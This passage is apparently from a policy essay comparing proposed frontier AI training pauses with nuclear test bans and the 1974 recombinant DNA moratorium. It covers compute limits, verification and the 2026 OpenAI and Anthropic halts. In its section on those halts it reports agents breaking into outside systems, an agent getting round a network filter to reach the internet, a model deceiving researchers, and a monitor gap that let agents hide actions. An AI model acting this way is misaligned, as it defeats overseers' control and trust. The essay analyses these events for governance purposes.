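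A shortage of experts keeps work from moving elsewhere only if those experts accept the halt or cannot leave. In 1974 the recombinant DNA field was so small that a biologist who went abroad to do an experiment deferred under the moratorium would have met the same disapproval there. By 1978 scientists accepted that human insulin experiments could go ahead under containment, so Gilbert had no reason to hide his trip abroad to do them.

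Foreign law can keep work from moving abroad or make the move less dangerous. National policies against heritable editing, for example, leave companies fewer countries to move to. A funder can also make its conditions apply abroad, as NIH did with Fouchier, but it then depends on foreign institutions to report what they find.

### Chips and data centres

Frontier AI training needs advanced chips and large data centres, which are much scarcer than fertility clinics. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. A country without these chips cannot quickly make its own, so governments that control the supply could keep a paused training run from moving there.

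Governments have less control over chips that companies have already installed. Gilbert had to fly his materials to England, but an AI developer can rent a foreign data centre over the internet without moving its staff. It can also copy a partly trained model to another country. Chip controls therefore limit how much work moves abroad only if the owners of foreign data centres join the pause, or if governments can find out who is using those data centres and for what.

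Whether work moves also depends on the length of the pause. A large data centre usually takes a year or more to build, so during a pause of a few months developers could move training only to existing sites. If those sites were full, a relocated training run would have to displace other work, which might itself have been training. Over several years, companies could build new sites in countries outside the pause, so a shortage of sites would limit relocation less.

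The other limits are weaker for AI than they were for recombinant DNA in 1974. Experienced researchers are scarce, but a rival abroad can hire them, and many would not see training a large model as breaking professional norms. Few if any countries prohibit training runs because of their size. A government could block the easiest way around its pause by applying it to its own companies wherever they train models, much as the 2014 pause covered US-funded research in Rotterdam.

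Such a law would not bind a foreign developer that already had its own chips, staff and plans. That developer would be in the same position as France in 1958. It would carry out its planned training runs with or without the pause, so those runs would not count as displacement. Any extra runs would count if it could carry them out only because customers, investors or researchers had left the paused companies.

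## Weapons tests, experiments, funding and AI training runs compared as things to pause

A pause's effects, and whether outsiders can check it, depend on what is paused. The table compares what earlier pauses covered with a frontier training run.

| | Nuclear test | Biological experiment | Research payment | Frontier training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a discrete act? | Yes | Partly, since it consists of many steps | Yes | Partly, since training can continue in stages |
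| Can outsiders detect it? | Usually, unless it is very small or muffled | Rarely, unless someone reports or publishes it | Yes, in the funder's records | They can find the data centre, but not easily what it is computing |
| Who performs it? | Governments | Universities, hospitals and companies | Funding agencies | A few companies |
| What progress continues without it? | Design, simulation and tests of parts | Other experiments and computer work | Privately and foreign-funded work | Inference, algorithm research, smaller runs and perhaps further training of existing models |
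| What does it earn? | Nothing directly | Publications, grants and sometimes a product | Nothing for the funder | Nothing until release, then possibly a great deal |
| How fast can it restart? | Days to years, depending on preparation | Days to months | Months, since proposals need review | Days, if the chips and saved model are ready |

An explosion happens in one place at one moment, although governments still have to agree on how small an explosion counts as a test. An experiment takes weeks, and most of its steps are ordinary laboratory work, so a rule has to specify which step it forbids. A training run has a start date and a planned amount of compute, but it is less discrete than an explosion because developers go on training the model after the first run ends. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI held back reinforcement learning runs that its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes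 as being for "future versions of Astra", the company's flagship model.

Governments carry out nuclear tests, so a test ban needs only a few signatures. Only a few companies train frontier models, but a government has to regulate or persuade them. Hatz lists the role of such non-state developers among critics' reasons for doubting the nuclear comparison.

Governments did not earn revenue from weapons tests, and for most scientists a delayed experiment means a delayed publication. An AI developer spends money on a training run and can recover it only after releasing the model, before a rival's model overtakes it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released a new version of Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Investors at that valuation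 expect better models to follow, so a long pause could cost a company much more than the sales of one delayed model.

How quickly a paused activity can restart depends mostly on preparation. The Soviet Union set off a nuclear device within days of announcing in 1961 that it would resume testing, whereas preparing the Nevada site for a test today could take 18 months or more. An AI developer regularly saves copies of a model's parameters during training and can resume from the latest one. The chips stay in place during a pause and can do other work, so they remain ready for training. Other parties to an AI pause might therefore get almost no warning before someone left it.

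### What a training pause leaves free

Under the test bans, weapons designers could still draw up new warheads and, later, use simulation in place of tests, but they lost their best evidence that a new design would work. The 2014 funding pause did not restrict privately funded work, but few companies wanted to do the paused experiments.

A training pause would probably leave more room for progress. Companies could keep selling existing models and spend the income on research. They could also get better results from those models by giving them better tools, clearer instructions or more computing time for each question. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) acknowledges this problem in a draft treaty, which states that dangerous systems will need less compute over time because of better algorithms and other improvements, such as new prompting methods.

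A limit on the size of each training run also leaves a gap for further training of existing models. If a pause forbids any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later improve it with a reinforcement learning run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each run would be legal, but together they would use 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Counting all the compute used to train a model would close this gap, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines its limits this way.

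Such a count creates a different problem for models that are already over the limit when the pause begins. Forbidding further training of these models would prevent developers from using it to correct dangerous behaviour, but exempting them would let developers keep improving the most capable models. An exemption for safety training would be hard to enforce, because the same run can make a model both more obedient and more capable.

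### How efficiency gains weaken a compute limit

A fixed compute limit also becomes looser as algorithms and data improve. If developers need g times less compute each year to reach a given capability, then after t years they need

C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ,

where C₀ is the compute they needed at the start. The table shows how much compute would match the capability of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

| Years since the pause began | Efficiency improves 3 times a year | Efficiency improves 6 times a year |
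|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

After two years, a developer could match the capability that the pause was meant to rule out with one ninth of the original compute at the slower rate, or one thirty-sixth at the faster rate. A developer that trained up to the limit would have a model as capable as one that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ or 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, respectively, when the pause began.

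Estimates of the real rate vary widely. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012 (range 5 to 14 months). At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year (range 1.8 to 5.3), and the range over two years is 3 to 28. The data end in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of frontier training, so the current rate could be outside that range.

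The growth might also slow during a pause, because a pause would stop the large runs researchers need to find out whether some ideas work at scale. But they could still test many ideas in small runs, and AI models might help them find new ideas faster. Nobody has measured how these effects would balance, because no long pause has taken place.

Miotti's draft treaty prohibits systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the parties would meet at least once a year to review that limit. He expects them to lower it over time. The 2025 draft agreement also prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, although algorithms had improved for two years since Miotti's draft. If efficiency tripled each year, a run at the limit in 2025 would match a 2023 run that used nine times as much compute.

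The 2025 draft gives an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January. The limit would have ruled out this training run, which used only four times the permitted compute. Developers could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 15 months if training efficiency improved threefold a year, or after about nine months if it improved sixfold.

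Lowering the limit regularly would offset improvements in algorithms but create political trouble. Each reduction would bring smaller companies and eventually universities under the rules, and the parties would have to agree on how much algorithms had improved. The Soviet refusal in 1959 to reopen the technical basis of the Geneva talks suggests that such revisions could be hard to negotiate. To reduce the need for them, the 2025 draft would also restrict research on algorithms. This would slow the efficiency gains, but inspectors would have to monitor research as well as chips.

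### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

The pauses AI companies carried out in 2026 were much narrower than a general halt to training. They began in July, after OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Meanwhile, it found that its Astra model might be able to attack well-protected computer systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow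 Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, when it had new safety and security requirements in place. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Even so, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its frontier research and estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 percent as much compute as the model activity it monitored.

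The next halt followed an incident on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that an agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web without access to the live internet. When the search tool returned useless results, the agent tried to reach other search engines directly. It later found a gap in the filter on the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run permanently, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and retested its defences.

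That wording is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, pre-training could have continued, because a model does not use tools while it learns to predict text. OpenAI mentioned only reinforcement learning and internal inference when it announced the restart, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Customers kept access to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's models for software developers, according to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026).

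OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave reporters a milder explanation, saying that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation and describing its work to users. Cancelling a release keeps a model away from customers, but the company still has the trained model and what it learned from building it.

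Anthropic paused some AI testing and training after three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which its Claude models reached outside systems during security tests. Reuters reported that Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly stopped its internal ones. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model practises tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

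| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | After stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Break-in and Astra's abilities | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Once new security requirements were in place |
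| OpenAI, September | An agent reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference of the most capable models | 11 days by the company's count | 1 October, after repairs and tests |
| OpenAI, September | Poor results in internal tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | None; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic, summer | Three incidents in security tests | External cybersecurity evaluations | Several weeks | By 31 August, with new safeguards |
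| Anthropic, summer | The same incidents | Riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for most | Some still paused on 31 August |

Anthropic's later delay of at least six weeks to its next flagship model is the only one of these company pauses that clearly affected pre-training. The others mostly stopped activities in which a model could take actions, because the companies worried about what it might do during training or testing. Someone who fears the next generation of models would want to stop work that makes models more capable, whether or not it involves tools. Both concerns apply to reinforcement learning, which often lets a model take actions and makes it better at them.

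The pauses had little visible effect on product releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two smaller GPT-6 models later that month and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) judged in August that both companies were slowing some work but "neither is stopping". However, the models might have come out sooner without the pauses.

### What outsiders could check

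The start and end dates of these pauses come from the companies. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August and disclosed this on 1 September. On 1 October it resumed the work it had paused in September, but it did not announce this until 23 October, so for 22 days the public could not know that the pause had ended. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, apparently counting from 20 September, when it stopped a single run. The public learned of the wider pause on 25 September, six days before it ended.

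Outsiders also missed a pause while it was happening. According to Axios, Anthropic said in mid-August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a halt like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had itself paused some reinforcement learning for several weeks after the July incidents.

Independent reviewers did get some access to OpenAI's systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its released products, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The review covered security, and nobody had asked the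 reviewers to certify that a training run had stopped.

The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), OpenAI said in September that it would restart training only when it was "confident" in its additional safeguards. The promise to repair the gap and test the system again was more specific and gave the company a task it could finish. An outside inspector could have checked those two steps, but would have had trouble checking the company's confidence.

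OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 the company was still training frontier models without live internet access, and it lists pausing and holding back models among the company's normal safety measures. Internet access during training will return when better safeguards justify it, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what those safeguards would be. Anthropic's last detailed account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* from the end of August, says some of its training environments still needed manual review and others were waiting for a better monitoring program.

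### Easier to police than biology, harder than explosions

Supporters of an AI pause argue that governments could police AI training more easily than biological research because training needs large amounts of scarce hardware. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation, to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By contrast, a biologist can often do a forbidden experiment in the same room, and with the same enzymes and bacteria, as a permitted one.

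Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, estimate in Mint that training a model well beyond Astra's scale would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Governments could intervene at several points in the supply chain for these chips. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and it buys its mirrors from a single German company. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

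The authors have a stake in this argument because their proposal to make only chips that cannot train models depends on it. They admit that a single computer training a small model might be impossible to detect. They also warn that a pause might fail unless governments first thoroughly counted the chips already in use.

The 2025 draft agreement describes how such a count could work. Police and intelligence agencies would trace chip sales, look for unusual electricity use, question informants and inspect suspicious sites at short notice. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s provide. The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

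Sceptics reply that training is much harder to detect than an explosion, and Hatz reports that critics of the nuclear comparison stress the difficulty of detecting digital work. A nuclear test sends out shock waves and sometimes debris that cross borders, so a government can detect many of a rival's tests from its own territory. A training run uses electricity and produces heat, but so does any busy data centre. The experts at Geneva in 1958 had to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, but neither side could produce earthquakes as cover. An AI developer, however, can run training alongside customer work in the same building.

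The Berkeley paper answers that a cheat would have to deceive the world about a huge fleet of chips for a long time, for instance by pretending to serve customers. This is a fair point about very large runs. A run that lasts months gives employees time to report it and inspectors time to visit, whereas an explosion is over before an inspector can arrive. The point is less persuasive for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its computing time attempting tasks, just as it does when it works for customers. Inspectors might need to check whether the model's parameters were changing, which an electricity meter would not show.

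Which side is right therefore depends largely on whether inspectors can enter the data centres. With a register of chips and permanent access to large data centres, inspectors could probably police frontier training more easily than a biology experiment. Without that access, a government could identify its rival's data centres but would know less about their use than American officials knew about Soviet tests in 1961. According to the 2025 draft, inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, a much greater intrusion than the one Khrushchev refused.

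The advantage of scarce hardware would also shrink as training became more efficient. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 chips about 29 days and 16 chips almost 500 years. If efficiency tripled every year for five years, the 16 chips could match the result in about two years. If it rose sixfold every year, they could do so in about 23 days. Inspectors would then have to find a single rack of chips, which could be as hard to find as a small biology laboratory. Five years of such gains are far from certain, particularly if the pause also restricted research on algorithms, but they are possible within the decade or more that the Berkeley authors think a pause could last.

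## How the precedents have been used in the AI pause debate since 2023

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. Since then, supporters of a pause have usually cited the Asilomar conference and nuclear arms agreements as proof that a pause is possible, while sceptics have cited the same precedents to argue that it would fail.

### The 2023 letter and its precedents

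The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter's signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit.

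The signers argued that "society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects on society". A footnote gave four examples: human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics. It did not mention recombinant DNA, but the Future of Life Institute soon made that the main precedent. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, cited Asilomar in response to a question about whether anyone had done this before.

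The letter quotes one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, that advanced AI should be "planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources". AI researchers, entrepreneurs and other experts drew up the principles in January 2017, at an invitation-only conference the institute held at Asilomar. The principles are voluntary and did not stop any research.

Commentators quickly compared the letter with the one Paul Berg and his colleagues published in 1974. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* noted that the biologists had halted only some kinds of experiments and later agreed on how risky each kind was, while the AI field had principles but no such agreement. The article also relays what Berg saw as the main difference, that most recombinant DNA researchers worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas most AI scientists work for private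 companies.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, point out that the biologists and the AI researchers acted in opposite order. The biologists stopped first, to give experts time to meet and write rules. The AI researchers met and wrote principles first, and the call for a pause came six years later.

Berg and his colleagues promised to put off their own experiments, while most people who signed the 2023 letter had no giant training run to give up. Staff at the institute wrote that letter after consulting AI researchers. Its limit was also vaguer than the one Berg's group set. The institute suggested using training compute to decide which systems were more powerful than GPT-4, but OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained GPT-4, so a rival could not have calculated the limit.

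No major AI company announced a pause in response to the letter. When the six months ran out, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). More than 30,000 people had signed by then.

### Asilomar as proof that rivals can stop

*What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (Fountain, 2026), an October radio report, presents Asilomar as the solution to a collective action problem in which every competitor might prefer a slower race but none wants to slow down alone. If biologists solved this problem, perhaps AI companies can too. The institute adds that stepping back in 1975 built public trust and so sped up biotechnology in the long run.

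Sceptics answer that the biologists were competing for publications, not for a market. In September 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credited Asilomar with keeping research from outrunning safety, but warned that "commercial rivals rarely hold back". It gave the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max airliner while under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The article argued that OpenAI and Anthropic faced greater pressure because both wanted to dominate the market before selling shares to the public.

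The Future of Life Institute had already replied to this objection in 2023. It believed that the companies would like a pause, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove the pressure to continue. Biotechnology gives this reply some support, since most companies followed the NIH Guidelines voluntarily. But the Guidelines let Genentech make insulin, so companies could comply and still earn money, whereas a pause on frontier training would hold back the product AI companies sell.

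The commercial objection is therefore strong against a voluntary pause, particularly a long one, but weaker against a law that stops every competitor at once. The 2023 signers wanted such a law if the companies did not act.

Like earlier critics, Blue and Hogan regard the 1975 Asilomar conference as self-regulation by insiders. They think the 2017 conference repeated this fault and also promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority today. They cite a reunion in 2000, where many of the original organisers joined philosophers, lawyers and officials. The participants concluded that the 1975 model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinions had become too polarised for consensus and commercial interests had made it harder to trust scientists to govern themselves.

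Berg defended the narrow agenda, saying the 1975 meeting succeeded because it dealt with plausible risks that technical experts could address. Supporters of the AI letter can also quote its statement that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" and cite its calls for new regulators, outside audits and legal liability. The charge of self-regulation applies much more to the 2017 principles than to the letter.

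Wider participation would not necessarily produce a longer pause. The residents who reviewed recombinant DNA research in Cambridge in 1976 had no stake in it, and they let it go ahead after about six months.

### Nuclear agreements as proof that enemies can agree

The nuclear comparison became common within months of the letter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recounts that leading AI scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The UN secretary-general proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. In June 2023, Afina and Lewis (2023) objected in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the comparison was distorting the debate about regulation.

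Supporters use the nuclear record to show that states can limit a dangerous technology without trusting each other. They draw on several agreements:

- ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, by a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites the US–Soviet arms talks known as SALT as evidence that small steps build enough trust for larger ones.
- *AI breakout time* uses the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Breakout time is how long a country would need to make material for a bomb once it decided to break its promises. A deal that keeps this time long gives other countries a chance to respond.
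- The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites an agreement of November 2024 between the United States and China not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more cautious. It is fairly pessimistic about international restraint, but says that political will could change dramatically and that governments have made efforts of the necessary size before.

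Drafts of AI agreements also borrow from existing treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* pairs its proposed text with a discussion of precedents. The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on an executive council, and each could verify compliance independently. As in the Cold War agreements, the two strongest rivals would have to restrain themselves.

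Several of these precedents did not last. In 2002 the United States left the missile defence treaty that came out of SALT, and in 2018 it left the Iran deal. *AI breakout time* attributes the Iran deal's collapse to political pressures that had little to do with its design. This is a fair defence of the design, but an AI agreement would face the same kinds of pressure. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that people began to recommend arms control for AI just as several arms control treaties were collapsing.

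The most disputed precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs. In August 2026, Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* rejected a similar treaty for AI because four more countries had since acquired the bomb. It argued that American protection of allies did more than the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

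Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* replies that nine nuclear powers is remarkably few. Jet engines, radar and computers date from the same decade as the bomb and spread almost everywhere. Even fairly poor countries proved able to build nuclear weapons, yet most did not.

A *Foreign Affairs* essay, published in Russian by the Azerbaijani news site Minval in September 2026, explains why few countries have nuclear weapons. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes, and Israel bombed those of Iraq and Syria. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built it because they were determined to and could withstand the pressure. The essay concludes that the non-proliferation treaty worked only with the help of powerful states and often failed to stop a determined country.

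That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the treaty for AI, because the most determined developers are in the United States and China, which no outside power can easily coerce. The test bans are a closer precedent because they restrained the leading powers themselves. They also show how limited such an agreement may have to be, since the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

Free Beacon also criticises American politicians who want to stop building AI data centres at home, calling this "unilateral disarmament". Unilateral halts to nuclear testing have a mixed record. Gorbachev's first moratorium soon ended, but the American halt of 1992 has lasted, probably helped by the large American lead in test data. An American AI developer that stopped alone would have a much less durable lead. The draft agreement estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around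 six months.

### The slowdown debate of autumn 2026

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in frontier AI so that safety work could keep up. He proposed placing outside safety reviewers inside AI companies, setting common standards among companies in democratic countries, and eventually reaching global agreements. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google supported him. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, and the investor David Sacks opposed him. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China.

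Amodei has encouraged the nuclear comparison. According to Minval, he recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees and has likened himself to Leo Szilard, a physicist who worked on the bomb and tried to limit its dangers. Szilard is a discouraging model, because a study reviewed by Hatz found that his prewar efforts to persuade other physicists to keep their work on nuclear fission secret had limited or ambiguous success at best.

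Critics of the slowdown cited instead the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* explains that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead, and that China has recently read calls for an AI slowdown the same way. Amodei's proposal is open to this reading because it includes strict limits on chip exports.

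Supporters of an agreement can answer that the Baruch Plan was a first attempt. The superpowers later made agreements that left neither obviously behind. Hatz cites one researcher's conclusion that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in keeping the bomb from spreading. By that reasoning, China would be more likely to join a pause if it also feared losing control of AI, or if the terms did not keep it in second place.

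The two sides disagree about whether there is time to negotiate. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* notes that it took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority. The *Foreign Affairs* essay adds that the destruction of Hiroshima had already made the danger obvious to everyone, whereas AI incidents have so far seemed remote to most people.

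*“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, by Shapira, reports that Jeremie and Edouard Harris expect the two presidents to agree on a pause directly with each other after a deadly AI accident. The Harrises, who have advised the US government on AI risk, talked to arms control negotiators and concluded that a US–China treaty is unlikely. The Senate would have to approve a treaty, and the technology to verify a Chinese pause does not yet exist.

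The history of nuclear testing supports their doubts about the Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. It also shows that a halt does not need a treaty, since the three nuclear powers of the time stopped testing in 1958 under separate declarations. But those declarations left basic terms unsettled, and presidents improvising an AI pause in an emergency would probably do the same unless their officials had prepared terms beforehand.

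### A pause built into chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a proposal for a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Manufacturers would switch to inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training needs. Nautilus reports that the chips could also block any model that had not passed safety standards. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. Some training-capable chips could remain in internationally supervised centres for declared scientific work.

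The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, but only if each can verify that the other has paused too. It does not assume that the two countries trust each other. The researchers think the United States could also pause alone for a while to encourage China to join.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English, argue that the pause could last because the two countries are in a repeated game. A country that cheats may gain at once but loses the benefits of the agreement later. In the textbook version of this argument, a country keeps its promise if

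G < p × L × δ ÷ (1 − δ),

where G is the immediate gain from cheating, p is the chance of being caught, and L is the loss in each later period if the agreement collapses. The patience factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the country values the next period compared with the present one.

Suppose G is 10, L is 2 and δ is 0.9. The right-hand side is then 18 × p, so cheating does not pay if the chance of being caught is above about 56 percent. If δ falls to 0.8, the right-hand side is at most 8, and cheating pays even if detection is certain. The paper concedes that American and Chinese leaders may not be patient enough.

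A larger problem is that the argument depends on the game continuing on similar terms after someone cheats. The Soviet Union gained at most a temporary advantage when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961, and the United States soon responded. A government that expected the first superhuman AI to give it permanent dominance might not be deterred by later losses. If it instead expected to lose control of the system, it would see nothing to gain from cheating.

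The paper appeals to nuclear history in a single sentence, saying that it suggests an agreement is "worth trying". Its case depends far more on the concentrated supply of chips. Hatz reports that researchers who compare chips with uranium acknowledge two differences: chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and a trained model, unlike a bomb, can be copied.

### How researchers draw nuclear analogies

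Hatz sorted the 43 works in her 2025 review by the problem they address. Some deal with the early control of a new technology, others with rivalry between states, international institutions or domestic safety rules. Only some of them propose copying a nuclear institution. She identifies three other uses of the comparison:

- It supplies concepts. One proposal turns mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects.
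- It provides warnings. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the American bomb project, which suggests that an AI company could not rely on secrecy to buy time for safety work.
- It makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since governments seriously considered international control of atomic energy in the 1940s.

The analogy fails most often when researchers try to transfer an institution directly. Many works discuss an IAEA for AI, but most also list reasons it would struggle: software is hard to monitor, private companies are involved, AI changes faster than institutions do, and there is no agreement about the danger comparable to the reaction after Hiroshima. One author is more hopeful, arguing that inspectors could make verification manageable by concentrating on chips.

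Hatz still finds the comparison useful, which is a good reason to study the nuclear record but a weaker reason to pause AI. The radical proposals of the 1940s failed, so they show that politicians may consider international control, but not that they will accept it.

She also found that early works drew on the 1940s for the comparison, when scientists were warning about a weapon that did not yet exist, while later ones drew on deterrence, inspections and arms treaties. AI may be changing so quickly that by the time researchers finish studying one period of nuclear history, another has become more relevant.

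### The historical claims checked

The table compares common claims with the historical record.

| Claim | Made by | Verdict | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society has paused cloning, germline editing, gain-of-function research and eugenics | Future of Life Institute | Partly accurate | Many countries ban reproductive cloning and heritable editing. The US funding pause covered three kinds of virus and had ended by 2017. Eugenics lost support but was never paused. |
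| Scientists halted recombinant DNA experiments because of hazards in the 1960s and 1970s | Future of Life Institute | Partly accurate | The halt began in 1974 and covered two types of experiments. The technique did not exist in the 1960s. |
| The Asilomar conference paused gene editing | Fountain | Wrong | The pause began seven months earlier, and the conference ended most of it. The work involved joining DNA from different organisms, long before modern gene editing. |
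| Asilomar was self-regulation by insiders | Blue and Hogan | Partly accurate | This is true of the conference. NIH then imposed binding rules on its grantees, and Cambridge passed a law. |
| Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 nuclear powers, but there are only nine | Minval | Partly accurate | There are nine. Kennedy was warning of a possibility, not making a firm forecast. |
| Four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Free Beacon | Partly accurate | Israel probably had the bomb before the treaty took effect. |
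| The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to lock in the American lead | Homeland Security Newswire | Accurate | Historians also cite secrecy, sovereignty and growing Cold War tension. |
| The United States and China agreed in 2024 to keep nuclear decisions out of AI's hands | The Korea Times | Accurate | The two presidents affirmed the principle but set up no way to check compliance. |

In March 1963, Kennedy described how far nuclear weapons might spread if efforts to stop them failed, and he used the danger to argue for a test ban. His warning is often quoted as a forecast that the treaty proved wrong. Because the warning was conditional, the difference between his figures and today's nine nuclear-armed states does not measure what the treaty achieved.

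Free Beacon reaches its figure of four by subtracting the five recognised powers from today's nine. That includes Israel, which is widely believed to have built its first weapons by 1967, and omits South Africa, which built six in the following decades and then dismantled them. Correcting for both still gives four countries that acquired the bomb after 1970, but only three that kept it. The treaty failed to attract India, Israel and Pakistan, so they did not break it by building weapons. North Korea did join, but announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test.
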